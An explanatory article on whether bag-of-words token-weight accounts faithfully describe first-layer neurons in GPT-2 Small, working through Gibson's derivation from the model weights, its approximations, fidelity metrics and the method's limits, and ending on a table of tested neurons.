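# Fidelity of bag-of-words explanations of neurons in language models

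## What a bag-of-words account of a neuron claims

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The network contains many thousands of small computing units called neurons, each of which produces one number at every token. A bag-of-words account describes what makes a neuron respond by listing tokens and giving each a weight. It predicts the neuron's response at some point in a text by adding up the weights of the tokens in the stretch leading up to that point. It may count nearer tokens for more, but otherwise ignores their order.

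Such a list appeals mainly because it is easy to read. A neuron's own parameters are hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning, whereas a list with "colour" and "favour" at one end and "color" and "favor" at the other immediately suggests that the neuron separates British from American writing. The list may not be true of the network, however. In the most developed case, *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) derives such lists from the weights of GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Most of the evidence on such accounts comes from models that, by present standards, are small, old or, like GPT-2 Small, both.

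### One token through the first layer

Suppose the text so far reads "the colour of the", and follow the last token, "the", through the first layer of GPT-2 Small.

The model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and stores an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, for each one. It looks up the embedding for "the" and adds a second vector that depends only on the position in the text. The sum is the starting value of a running total, kept separately for each token, to which every later part of the network adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream carries results from one part of the network to the next but does no computing itself.

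A step called LayerNorm standardises the stream before any part uses it. LayerNorm shifts the 768 numbers to average zero, divides them by a measure of their overall size, and applies a learnt scale and offset. Only the division is nonlinear, because the divisor depends on the whole vector.

The attention heads come next. This layer has twelve, and only they bring in information from other tokens. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. To update "the", it multiplies the query of "the" with the key of "the" and of every earlier token, which gives one score per token. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, the softmax denominator, so that they add up to one. If three tokens score 0, 0 and 0.7, the exponentials are about 1, 1 and 2, the denominator is about 4, and the tokens receive about 25, 25 and 50 per cent of the attention. The head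 averages the value vectors, weighted by these shares, and applies one more matrix multiplication to produce its output. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the heads of a layer work independently and their outputs add up in the stream.

After attention, the stream at "the" is the sum of the embedding of "the", its position vector, and twelve different averages over the text so far. LayerNorm standardises this sum again, and the layer's 3,072 neurons each receive the result. Each neuron multiplies the 768 numbers by its own 768 weights, then adds up the products and a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation. A fixed curve, GELU, turns the pre-activation into the activation, and only the activation affects the rest of the network.

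Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined the curve as

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. An older function, ReLU, multiplies the input by either zero or one, so a ReLU neuron is plainly off below zero and on above it. GELU slides between the two. A pre-activation of −3 gives an activation of −0.004, −1 gives −0.16, 0 gives 0, 1 gives 0.84 and 3 gives 2.996. Nowhere on this curve does the neuron switch on. Anyone who speaks of a GELU neuron "firing" has picked a threshold, and the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the response crosses that threshold, moves when someone picks another.

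### A score made of word weights

The phrase "bag of words" comes from text classification and is older than neural language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define it in their textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* as an unordered set of words that keeps only how often each word occurs. Naive Bayes is the classic way to classify texts with such a bag. For each class, it multiplies the class's frequency, called the prior, by the probability of each of the text's words in that class, then picks the class with the largest product. It is called "naive" because it assumes that, within a class, each word occurs independently of the others.

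Take an invented vocabulary of three words and two classes, British and American texts.

| Word | Share of words, British | Share of words, American | Ratio | Weight (log₂ of the ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 4% | 1% | 4 | +2 |
| color | 3% | 6% | ½ | −1 |
| the | 93% | 93% | 1 | 0 |

A six-word text contains "colour" twice, "color" once and "the" three times. Multiplying the words' British-to-American likelihood ratios gives 4 × 4 × ½ × 1 × 1 × 1 = 8, so if both classes are equally common, the odds are 8 to 1 that the text is British. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the product into the sum 2 + 2 − 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3. So naive Bayes gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in the text. If American texts were four times as common as British ones, it would also add −2 to the total, much as a neuron adds its bias.

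A neuron behind an attention head can do nearly the same sum. Let the head turn "colour" into the vector (2, 5), "color" into (−1, 5) and "the" into (0, 1), and let the neuron's weights be (1, 0), so that it reads the first number and disregards the second. If the head spreads its attention evenly over the six words, the average vector is (0.5, 3) and the neuron reads 0.5. That is the naive Bayes total of 3 divided by six. It works for any vectors, since reading an average gives the same result as averaging the readings:

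w · (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ) = a₁(w · v₁) + a₂(w · v₂) + … + aₙ(w · vₙ).

Here w holds the neuron's weights, v₁ to vₙ are the token vectors, and a₁ to aₙ are the attention shares. For each token, the product w · v is a single number called its token contribution. The bag-of-words account is a table of these numbers for the whole vocabulary.

The neuron does not match naive Bayes exactly, because naive Bayes sums the evidence and the neuron averages it. Adding 54 more occurrences of "the" to the six-word text leaves the naive Bayes total at 3 and the odds at 8 to 1, but lowers the neuron's reading from 0.5 to 0.05. With a bias of −0.2, the neuron would be positive for the short text and negative for the long one. A real head also gives nearby tokens more attention than distant ones. If it gives the three words of "colour the color" shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, with the largest share going to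 the latest word, the reading is 0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.1. If the words are reversed, the reading is −0.2 + 0 + 1 = 0.8. Order now matters, but only through distance, which a bag-of-words account in the sense used here allows for.

In the real network, two steps make a token's contribution depend on its context. The softmax denominator depends on every token in view, so the share of attention that "colour" receives depends on the words around it. The LayerNorm divisor depends on the whole residual stream. Gibson replaces both with values that do not change with the surrounding text, taking the softmax denominators from a single sample text. The averages supply only part of the pre-activation. The rest comes from the current token's embedding, the position vector, the remaining heads and the bias.

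Neuron 704 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small is a real example of a neuron like the toy one. Gibson found "favour", "centre" and "colour" among the 50 tokens with the highest contributions, and "favor", "center" and "color" among the 50 with the lowest. But the top 50 also include "BBC", "Melbourne" and "NHS", and the bottom 50 include "Texas", "GOP" and "baseball". "Recogn" ranks near the top, presumably because GPT-2 has a single token for "recognize" but has to split "recognise". A label such as "British spelling" would miss much of this, and even Gibson's broader "Commonwealth vs American English" summarizes the list but can't replace it.

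Both halves of the idea predate this work. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined all 144 attention heads of BERT, an early Google model that reads text in both directions, on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Some heads, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention so widely that no single word typically got more than a tenth of it. The paper describes their output as roughly a "bag-of-vectors" representation of the sentence. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used probing, which means recording activations on labelled text and training simple classifiers to predict the label from one neuron or a few. In the Pythia models, seven research models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, it found single neurons that respond to French text or to code in the programming language Go. Probing requires a labelled corpus, while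 Gibson's method needs the weights and one sample text but covers only the first layer.

### Which tokens the account looks at

A weighted sum over the context is one of several accounts that use nothing but tokens, and each suits a different sort of neuron.

The simplest bag-of-words account is a token look-up table, which stores one activation for each token in the vocabulary and ignores the preceding tokens. Gurnee and colleagues computed average activations per token to check their labels. Neurons that had seemed to respond to the names of athletes in particular sports turned out to respond to the sport's vocabulary in general, except for the supposed hockey neuron, which looked more like a neuron for Canada. A table is exact for some neurons, such as those in Pythia's first layer. That layer runs attention and neurons in parallel, so its neurons never receive the output of attention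 and depend only on the current token.

For other neurons, the table is inaccurate because activation depends on context as well as the token. One neuron in the seventh layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model responds to the token "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Suppose its activation on "return" is 2 in Go and 0 elsewhere, and one in ten occurrences of the token is in Go. The table would store the average, 0.2, which is wrong for every occurrence.

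Other neurons respond to short sequences. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound words such as "social security", whose parts have different meanings separately, and found many neurons in early layers that responded to the pair but mostly not to either word with a different partner. A weighted sum represents this poorly. If "social" and "security" each have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the sum correctly accepts the pair and rejects a lone word, but it also wrongly accepts two occurrences of "security", or the two words three sentences apart. An account of such a neuron has to list sequences, and the list can be long. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responded to "prime factors" and to many sequences unrelated to mathematics.

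The weighted sum works best when the property belongs to a whole stretch of text and many tokens each give a little evidence of it. Dialect, language and subject matter fit this description, but sentiment fits it less well. Jurafsky and Martin contrast "I really like this movie" with "I didn't like this movie", where the negation reverses the value of "like", so no fixed weight for "like" can be right in both. Real neurons also don't keep to one form. The French neuron also responds to a French name in the middle of non-French text, so describing it requires a table entry as well as a sum over the context.

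### What "faithful" can mean

Calling an account of a neuron faithful can mean at least three things. The account may give the neuron's correct value at each position, correctly give only whether the neuron fires, or be able to replace the neuron without changing the model's output.

An invented example shows how the first two differ. It gives a neuron's pre-activations at five positions and an account's predictions, which are always 1 too high.

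| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Account | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together along a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is 1, because a constant offset does not affect it. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the sum of the squared prediction errors divided by the sum of the squared distances of the true values from their mean. Here that is 5/10, or 0.5. An FVU of 0 means the predictions are perfect, and 1 means they are no better than always predicting the mean.

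With a firing threshold of 2.5, the neuron fires at positions 4 and 5, and the account predicts firing at 3, 4 and 5. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, here two out of three. Recall is the share of real firings that the account predicts, here two out of two. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, or 0.8 here. Accuracy, the share of positions where the account and the neuron agree, is a poor guide when firing is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets, of which 100 mention a certain pie company. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" has 99.99 per cent accuracy but zero recall.

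The size of an account's error also depends on whether values are compared before or after GELU. If the account predicts a pre-activation of −2.5 when the true value is −3, the activation is off by about 0.01. If it predicts 2.5 when the true value is 3, the activation is off by 0.51. An account can therefore be badly wrong about a neuron's negative range with almost no effect on the rest of the network, and accounts with the same score for pre-activations can produce quite different errors in what later layers receive.

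The third claim needs a replacement test, which substitutes the account's prediction for the neuron's activation, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much the output changes. The change is usually measured by the loss, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the token that came next. An account's good scores on predicting when a neuron fires do not settle the result of this test. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, followed the 70-million-parameter Pythia model through training and looked for neurons that distinguish German from English text. At some point in training, 229 neurons did so with an F1 above 0.85. The researchers then fixed each neuron at its average activation on English text, and for most of them the loss hardly changed on either language. The best detector was accurate well before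 it had much effect on the loss. It reached an F1 of 0.9 by the 13th saved copy of the model, but fixing its activation raised the loss on German text by only 0.4 per cent at the 20th copy, compared with more than 10 per cent at the 100th.

Quirke and colleagues compared neurons with a label rather than a bag-of-words account, but their result has the same consequence for bag-of-words accounts. If a neuron has no noticeable effect on the loss, an account that predicts the same constant everywhere will pass a replacement test, however wrong it is about when the neuron fires and how strongly. The problem is worse in larger models. When Gurnee and colleagues set a single French neuron to zero, the loss on French text rose by 8 per cent in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2 per cent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A small change in the output after a replacement is therefore hard to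 interpret without knowing how much the output changes when the neuron is switched off.

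## Deriving the account from the weights of GPT-2 Small

Gibson derives the token weights from the exact formula for a first-layer neuron's input, rather than fitting them to recordings of the neuron on a lot of text. The derivation simplifies the formula until only a sum of token weights is left. Each simplification introduces an error with a known cause, so it is often possible to predict which texts the account will get wrong.

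The derivation covers only the contextual contribution, the part of a neuron's pre-activation that comes from six of the layer's twelve attention heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10). Each of these contextual heads averages over a long stretch of earlier text.

### Splitting a key into content and position

In the first layer, an earlier token's key comes from the sum of its embedding and its position vector. Without LayerNorm, the head's score for the token would split into a content part and a position part. But LayerNorm first divides the sum by its length, which depends on both vectors, so "colour" at position 20 has a different divisor from "colour" at position 400 or "the" at position 20.

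Let e be the token's embedding, uᵢ the position vector where it stands, and uₙ the position vector of the current token. Leaving out a constant and the multiplication by the head's key matrix, the true key is

(e + uᵢ) / |e + uᵢ|,

and Gibson replaces it with

(e + uₙ) / |e + uₙ| + (uᵢ − uₙ) / √(|uᵢ|² + C²).

The first fraction is computed as if the earlier token were at the current position, so it depends only on which token it is. The second corrects for the token's actual position and depends only on position. C is a typical embedding length, the midpoint of the range of embedding lengths over the vocabulary.

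The replacement works because of two facts about GPT-2's weights. Token embeddings and position vectors are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity always below 0.15, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of their sum from their separate lengths. The length of the position vectors changes slowly along the text, so moving a token a few dozen places hardly alters its divisor. The divisor in the second fraction is cruder because it uses C for every token, although the true length varies by about 20 per cent either way.

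Subtracting uₙ reduces the error from the crude divisor. Suppose the position vectors at i and n would add 5.0 and 5.2 to the score. An error of 20 per cent on 5.0 is 1, which multiplies the raw attention by 2.7 because the head exponentiates its scores. After the subtraction, the divisor applies only to the difference of −0.2. An error of 20 per cent there is 0.04, which changes the raw attention by 4 per cent. The approximation is therefore most accurate near the current token, and most first-layer heads place most of their attention on the previous 50 tokens.

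Gibson measured the remaining error by the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between two attention patterns. If the true shares of three tokens are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and the approximate ones are 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, the differences add up to 0.10 and the distance is 0.05, so 5 per cent of the attention is in the wrong place. The typical distance for the six contextual heads was also 0.05 on 100 texts from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. The paper does not give a worst case.

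### What a misplaced 5 per cent can do

How much this matters to a neuron depends on which tokens lose the attention and which gain it. Each token's value vector, passed through the head and multiplied by the neuron's weights, gives a reading, and the head's contribution is the average of these readings. Moving attention from one token to another changes the average by the amount moved times the difference between the two readings. At worst, all of it moves from the token with the highest reading to the token with the lowest, so

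error from one head ≤ D × (highest reading − lowest reading) / s,

where D is the total variation distance and s is the scale by which LayerNorm divides the stream before the neurons.

If the readings run from −3 to 5 and the scale is 2, the bound is 0.05 × 8 / 2 = 0.2. Suppose that in a text of 50 tokens, one has a reading of 5, one has a reading of −3, and the other 48 are near zero. If the misplaced attention moves from tokens whose readings average 0.1 to tokens whose readings average −0.1, the error is 0.05 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.005, which is 40 times smaller than the bound. If the head spreads its attention evenly, the error can't reach the bound, because only 2 per cent of the attention is on the token with a reading of 5, and the worst case requires moving 5 per cent away from it.

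If all six heads reached the bound in the same direction, the errors would add up to 1.2, enough to move a neuron's activation from 0 to about 1.06, so the bound alone could not show that the account is accurate. Gibson relies instead on the fact that these neurons collect evidence from many tokens, so moving 5 per cent of the attention should not change their response drastically. This is reasonable for a neuron that responds to a topic, but less so for one that a single unusual token can activate. The bound also covers only the split keys, and the paper has no comparable bound for the effect of the later steps on a neuron's pre-activation.

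### The positional kernel

With the keys split, each score is a position part plus a content part, and exponentiating turns the sum into a product. A token's raw attention is then a position factor times a content factor. Rescaling the position factors so that they add up to one gives the positional kernel, which is the share of attention each earlier position would get if all tokens were identical. The attention that token i receives is

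kᵢ · c(xᵢ) / (k₁ · c(x₁) + … + kₙ · c(xₙ)),

where kᵢ is the kernel's weight for position i, xᵢ is the token there, and c(xᵢ) is its content factor.

For example, if three tokens have kernel weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and content factors of 2, 1 and 1, the products are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. These add up to 1.2, so the tokens receive 33, 25 and 42 per cent of the attention. The first token's content factor of 2 raises its share from 20 to 33 per cent, which is less than double, because the factor also raises the total.

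This step is pure algebra, so it adds no error beyond that from splitting the keys. Because the kernel weights add up to one, the softmax denominator is now the weighted average of the content factors of all the tokens in view.

Gibson found three types of kernel in the first layer. Local kernels concentrate on the nearest positions, uniform kernels weight all positions about equally, and slowly decaying kernels fall off gradually with distance. All six contextual heads have slowly decaying kernels. The kernels mostly keep their shape as the current position moves along the text, and they depend only weakly on the current token.

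### Why the softmax denominator hardly changes

The rest of the text now affects the attention a token receives only through the denominator. If the denominator were constant, each token's contribution would depend only on the token and its distance, as a bag-of-words account requires.

The argument that it is nearly constant is the same one that justifies opinion polls, namely that an average over many independent draws varies much less than a single draw. Gibson holds the current token fixed and treats the earlier tokens as independent draws from one distribution. The variance of the denominator is then

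(k₁² + k₂² + … + kₙ₋₁²) × variance of the content factor.

If the kernel weights 50 tokens equally, each weight is 0.02, each square is 0.0004, and the 50 squares add up to 0.02. The denominator's standard deviation is the square root of that sum, about 0.14, times the standard deviation of a single token's content factor. If that factor averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the denominator averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.07.

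The kernel needn't be flat. If its weights fall by 4 per cent with every step back, their squares add up to 0.0204, almost the same as for 50 equal weights. But for a local kernel with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the squares add up to 0.38. That leaves 62 per cent of the single-token spread, so treating the denominator as constant would be a serious mistake. The derivation therefore needs heads that attend widely. It also needs heads whose content factors don't vary too much to begin with, since the formula only scales down their variance.

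Gibson uses two standard inequalities to bound the probability of a given deviation. Chebyshev's divides the variance by the square of the deviation. In the example above, the variance is 0.005, so the chance that the denominator is off by 0.2 or more is at most 0.005 / 0.04, or 12.5 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality needs only the range of the content factor. If that runs from 0.5 to 2.5, the limit is 74 per cent, which is almost useless. (The paper's version omits a factor of 2 needed to cover deviations in both directions, but this doesn't affect the argument.) As with the attention error, large deviations should be much rarer in practice than these bounds guarantee.

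The weak point is the assumption of independence, because words in real text cluster. A paragraph that has just used "telescope" is more likely to use "galaxy", and a block of code contains long runs of brackets and few ordinary function words. If tokens with high content factors tend to occur together, their deviations cancel less. With 50 equally weighted tokens and a correlation of 0.1 between any two content factors, the variance ratio is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118, and the spread rises from 14 to 34 per cent of a single token's spread. Widening the kernel to 500 tokens would only reduce this to 32 per cent.

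Part of this clustering is consistent with Gibson's argument, because Gibson claims only that the denominator settles around a value that suits the text's distribution of tokens. That value may differ between a Java program and a novel. But a single account can work for all texts only if the values are close to each other, and this has to be checked by running the model because it can't be derived from the formula.

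The paper makes two such checks, both with "the" substituted as the current token. The first follows the denominators through a handful of texts. They are moderately stable within each text but sometimes differ in level between texts, most visibly for a Java program in head 2. The second compares 1,000 OpenWebText samples at the middle of the model's 1,024-token window. The denominators cluster around a common value, more tightly for some heads than others. Heads 0, 6 and 8 vary most because they weight stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") differently from other words, and the density of stop words differs a lot between texts. Programs produce outliers in heads 6 and 8. Gibson shows these results in plots but does not quantify the spread.

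An error in a denominator affects everything that head contributes. If the true value is 1.2 and the account uses 1.0, the account overstates the head's contribution by 20 per cent. This wouldn't change the contribution's sign, but when several heads partly cancel, a modest percentage error in one can become a large percentage error in the total. For example, if the account has one head contributing +3 and another −2, the total is +1. If the first head's true denominator is 20 per cent higher, its true contribution is +2.5 and the true total is +0.5, half of what the account predicts.

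### One table for six heads

So far each head has its own kernel, content factors and denominator. Getting to a single table of token contributions takes three more approximations.

Two of the approximations concern the step from attention to neuron. The value vectors go through the same LayerNorm as the keys, so they also depend on a token's position. Gibson again treats each earlier token as if it were at the current position. The account also replaces the scale of the LayerNorm before the neurons with one that depends only on the current token and its position. Gibson asserts that the scale varies little once those two are fixed, but does not separately measure the error from either substitution.

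The third approximation replaces the kernels of all six heads with their median. With separate kernels, the effect of a word that acts mainly through a shorter-reaching head would fade faster with distance than that of a word that acts mainly through a longer-reaching one, and the account would need six tables instead of one. Gibson justifies the shared kernel on the grounds that the six originals average over similar windows.

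This does less harm when the evidence is spread evenly. If British spellings occur throughout the last hundred tokens, a kernel that gives too much weight to the far tokens and too little to the near ones will still produce about the right average. But if the text has just switched from an American writer to a quotation from a British one, the near and far tokens are evidence for different spellings, and the average depends on the exact shape of the kernel. The account should therefore be least accurate shortly after a change of subject or style.

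With a shared kernel, the six heads' readings of a token add up to one number:

contribution(t) = sum over the six heads of c(t) × r(t) / (s × d).

For each head, c(t) is the content factor of token t, r(t) is the neuron's reading of it through that head, and d is the head's denominator. The LayerNorm before the neurons has the same scale s for all six heads.

### Fixing the current token and the denominators

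This number still depends on the current token, because that token supplies the query. Changing the query changes the content factors and denominators, and slightly changes the kernel. An account that allowed for every current token would need a table of 50,257 by 50,257 entries, or about 2.5 billion, for each neuron.

Gibson instead fixes the current token as " the" (the GPT-2 token with a leading space) and its position as the middle of the window. This is a sensible choice, since "the" occurs in almost every kind of English text and reveals little about the subject. But the resulting table only describes how the neuron responds to earlier text when the current token is " the". If the current token is "galaxy", the heads may weight the earlier tokens differently. The paper's accuracy tests substitute " the" at every position they measure, so they don't measure this error.

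That leaves the six denominators, which can't be computed from the weights alone because they depend on what text is like. Gibson takes them from a calibration text, a single sample chosen for its average density of stop words. Running the model on this sample gives one denominator per head, which then stays fixed. Once the sample is chosen, the account's table depends only on the weights and these six numbers.

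The final formula is

contextual contribution ≈ k₁ · contribution(x₁) + k₂ · contribution(x₂) + … + kₙ · contribution(xₙ).

Each neuron has one table with an entry for each token in the vocabulary, and all neurons share one set of kernel weights.

The subject of the calibration text hardly matters because so little comes from it. The method can find a neuron that responds to British English even if the text contains no British words, since the denominators depend only on how the heads distribute attention, not on what any neuron does. For example, neuron 704, which responds to Commonwealth English, was inactive on the calibration text. This is an advantage over methods that collect the texts on which a neuron responds most strongly. Those methods can only find what their texts contain, and their results can reflect a peculiarity of the collection rather than a property of the neuron.

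It matters whether the calibration text has typical denominators. Gibson suggests calibrating on a program when studying code or, more generally, sorting texts into groups by their denominators and giving each group its own constants. Either should make the account more accurate on unusual text. But each neuron would then have more than one list of weights, and anyone using the lists would first have to decide which one applied.

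### Choosing and reading the neurons

The contextual heads may have little effect on many first-layer neurons. To find the neurons they do affect, Gibson ranks each neuron's token contributions by absolute value and keeps the neuron if the 20th largest is above 5.0. Gibson set this threshold so that at least 100 neurons would pass. Using the 20th largest value instead of the largest prevents a few unusual tokens from getting a neuron selected on their own.

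A token with a contribution of 5 and a kernel weight of 0.02 raises the neuron's pre-activation by only 0.1, so it takes ten such tokens in the context to raise it by 1. The neurons therefore respond to evidence accumulated over many tokens, as one would expect if they detect topics or styles.

However, a neuron to which every token contributed exactly 6 would pass the test, even though its context could never change its response. The kernel weights add up to one, so adding 6 to every token's contribution adds 6 to the contextual contribution, whatever the text. The difference between a neuron's highest and lowest contributions would be a better measure of its sensitivity to context. The flaw makes no practical difference for neuron 704, because some tokens clearly raise its response and others clearly lower it.

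The 50 tokens that contribute most toward Commonwealth English include "defence", "programme", "whilst", "Labour", "Sydney", "Dublin" and the pound sign. The 50 with the lowest contributions include "defense", "program", "gotten", "mom", "attorney", "downtown" and "Seattle". Fragments of words also fall on the expected sides. "Analys", which starts "analyse", is near the top, and "analy", the part of "analyze" before the "z", is near the bottom. "Isis" is also among the top 50, probably because some British newspapers print the name of the militant group with a single capital.

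As in naive Bayes, the account adds up evidence for and against a class, so the tokens at the bottom do as much to make this a dialect neuron as those at the top. Suppose the last 50 tokens of an American newspaper's report from London include "London", "British" and "UK", and also "defense", "program", "center" and "toward". Suppose also that each of the first three contributes +6, each of the other four contributes −6, the remaining tokens contribute nothing, and every token has a kernel weight of 0.02. The total is 0.02 × (18 − 24) = −0.12, which correctly counts slightly against Commonwealth English. If the account kept only the positive tokens, the total would be +0.36, and the neuron would seem to respond to Britain as a subject.

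A topic label can easily lose this information. Gibson gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 the top 50 tokens of each selected neuron and asked it to name the topic. It labeled neuron 704 "UK Culture and Governance", which leaves out the American side entirely and doesn't fit "Sydney" or "Melbourne" either. Someone reading the label would expect the neuron to respond to an American essay on the House of Commons, but the full table might well predict the opposite.

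The sign of a token's contribution is partly a matter of convention. Adding 1 to every contribution and subtracting 1 from the neuron's bias makes some small negative contributions positive without changing the neuron's behaviour. A token is evidence against Commonwealth English if it pulls the average below what ordinary words would give, whatever the sign of its contribution. This distinction matters for the thousands of tokens in the middle of the table, though hardly for tokens as far apart as "favour" and "favor".

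The tokens between the two lists may account for much of the total effect on the neuron. The two lists of 50 cover only 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary, and many of their entries are uncommon words. Over a long text, a token with a contribution of 1 that occurs once in every 50 tokens adds as much as a token with a contribution of 10 that occurs once in every 500. So the lists show which tokens are the strongest evidence when they occur, but may not show what usually drives the neuron.

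The paper's appendix lists well over a hundred labelled neurons, on subjects such as cooking, cryptocurrency, American football and statute law. Many look convincing. The top tokens of neuron 508, labelled as astronomy, include "Jupiter", "telescope", "galaxies" and "Hubble". Some labels fit less well:

| Neuron | Label by DeepSeek-R1 | Some of the top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1382 | Medical Symptoms and Conditions | "showing", "suggests", "famous", "surprising", "headache", "malaria" |
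| 1408 | Sports Strategy and Analysis | "England", "£", "goals", "penalty", "squad", "favour" |
| 2498 | Policy Analysis | "ission", "oper", "itation", "provisions", "Furthermore" |

Neuron 1382 has only a few medical words among its top tokens. Neuron 1408 looks like a neuron for English football, which is narrower than its label and mixes a topic with a dialect. The account of each neuron is its table of contributions, so a poor label is not evidence against the account.

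The appendix has been filtered, so it can't show what share of the selected neurons make sense to a human reader. DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to drop neurons whose top tokens were mostly "glitch tokens", strings that don't look like ordinary words, and any neurons it classified as inappropriate. Gibson also left out several neurons whose contributions reflected stereotypes about race, gender and other protected characteristics. A weighted sum might describe the omitted neurons just as well as the ones that remain.

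### Where the derivation stops working

The method needs so little compute that all the experiments in the paper together took less than ten minutes on a single modest graphics processor. But it depends on two features of GPT-2's first layer that most parts of most language models lack.

The first layer's heads read the tokens before any information has moved between them. At that point "colour" is represented only by its embedding and its position, so it makes sense to give it one content factor and one reading. By the second layer, the first layer has added information from other tokens to the residual stream at "colour". The same word then has different vectors in different texts, so a table indexed by tokens no longer has a single right entry for it. Gibson leaves an extension to deeper layers for future work.

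The second is that GPT-2 represents position by adding a vector to each token's embedding. Other schemes can be easier to handle. T5, a family of models from Google, adds a learnt number to the attention score that depends on the distance between the two tokens. ALiBi, another scheme, subtracts a fixed penalty that grows in proportion to distance. In both, the score is already the sum of a content part and a position part, so the keys don't need to be split, and applying the softmax to the position part gives the kernel directly.

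Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) make the derivation harder. They rotate the query and key vectors, two dimensions at a time, by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key depends on the angle between them, which depends on both the tokens' content and the distance between the tokens. The attention therefore can't, in general, be written as a kernel weight times a content factor.

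A single pair of dimensions shows the problem. The fastest pair turns by one radian, or about 57 degrees, per token. Suppose that before rotation the key for "colour" points the same way as the query and the key for "color" points the opposite way, with all lengths equal to 1. At a distance of zero, "colour" scores 1 and "color" scores −1. At a distance of three tokens, the keys have turned by 172 degrees relative to the query, so "colour" scores −0.99 and "color" scores 0.99. No fixed pair of content factors can describe this reversal.

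Other pairs turn much more slowly. One that turns by a thousandth of a radian per token moves only 3 degrees in 50 tokens, and a head that relied on such pairs would rank tokens in nearly the same order throughout its window. A kernel and a table might still work well for that head. Rotary models can therefore have contextual heads, but the split has to be justified for each head separately, and it could fail without showing in the head's average behaviour.

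Gibson concludes more broadly from this that a rotary attention head could in principle do different things at different positions, such as finding earlier copies of the current token at even positions and finding what followed such a copy at odd ones. Researchers usually describe what a head does without mentioning position. A preliminary look at the Pythia models, which apply the rotation to a quarter of each head's dimensions, did not rule out such behavior.

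Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons for French text and for Go code in the Pythia models. Those neurons may well add up evidence from many tokens as neuron 704 does, but this derivation can't show that, because they are in later layers of a model with rotary position embeddings. The paper thoroughly investigates the full approximation only in GPT-2 Small.

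## Predicted and true responses compared in GPT-2 Small

The derivation gives good reasons to expect the account to be roughly right, but it sets no useful limit on how wrong the account can be about a particular neuron. Finding that out requires comparing its predictions with GPT-2 Small's true responses, which Gibson did twice. In the first check, Gibson predicted a neuron's whole pre-activation and judged the match from plots. In the second, which is in the paper, Gibson predicted only the contextual contribution and reported statistics. Neither check counted how often the predicted and true values fall on the same side of a firing threshold, so the claim that they usually do rests on Gibson's reading of the plots.

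### The first check: whole neurons

To predict a whole pre-activation, Gibson had to add everything the token table leaves out. The current token's embedding and position vector were easy to add because their effect on the neuron follows directly from the weights. Earlier tokens' position vectors also affect the neuron through the contextual heads, and Gibson estimated this effect from each head's positional kernel. Gibson assumed that the six other heads attend only to the current token.

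That assumption suits some heads better than others. Heads 1 and 5 attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. A copy has the same embedding as the original, so it makes little difference which one the head attends to. Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the previous five tokens, which helps the model recognise common sequences. The assumption discards everything these heads bring in from those tokens. Head 11 behaves much like the contextual heads but isn't one of the six, so the prediction leaves out its context as well.

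Gibson's example was neuron 1710, which responds to religious text. The predictions followed the overall shape of the true responses, but individual predictions were off by about 0.5 in either direction. Gibson concluded that the account tends to match neurons' decision boundaries but would not satisfy anyone who wanted bounds on the L2 distance. The L2 distance between two series is the square root of the sum of their squared differences, so every error adds to it. If a hundred predictions are each off by 0.5, the distance is 5, even if the account is always right about whether the neuron fires.

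Gibson thought that if the other approximations were accurate, most of the error would come from using the table for " the" regardless of the current token. Their accuracy is doubtful, given what the check assumed about heads 3, 4 and 7. The figure of 0.5 is also only a rough description of a plot. Gibson called the example typical but gave no statistics for other neurons.

### The second check: the contextual contribution

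Gibson avoids the problem of the current token by replacing it with " the" in the real model too. For example, to test the account at "Saturn" in the text "The probe reached Saturn in July", one runs the model on "The probe reached the", takes the combined output of the six contextual heads at the last position, and multiplies it by the neuron's input weights. The result is the true contextual contribution, which the account has to match. For the next position, one restores "Saturn" and replaces "in" with " the", so every position needs its own altered text. The calibration text is never one of the test texts.

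Gibson plots the results for four neurons, each on two texts. One text is on the subject that should activate the neuron, and the other is a control that should not.

| Neuron | Responds to | What Gibson reports |
|---|---|---|
| 508 | Astronomy | Works well; both texts have typical stop-word densities |
| 1710 | Religious text | Consistently underestimates the contribution on the Bible |
| 300 | British English | Plot only |
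| 1498 | Program code | Plot only |

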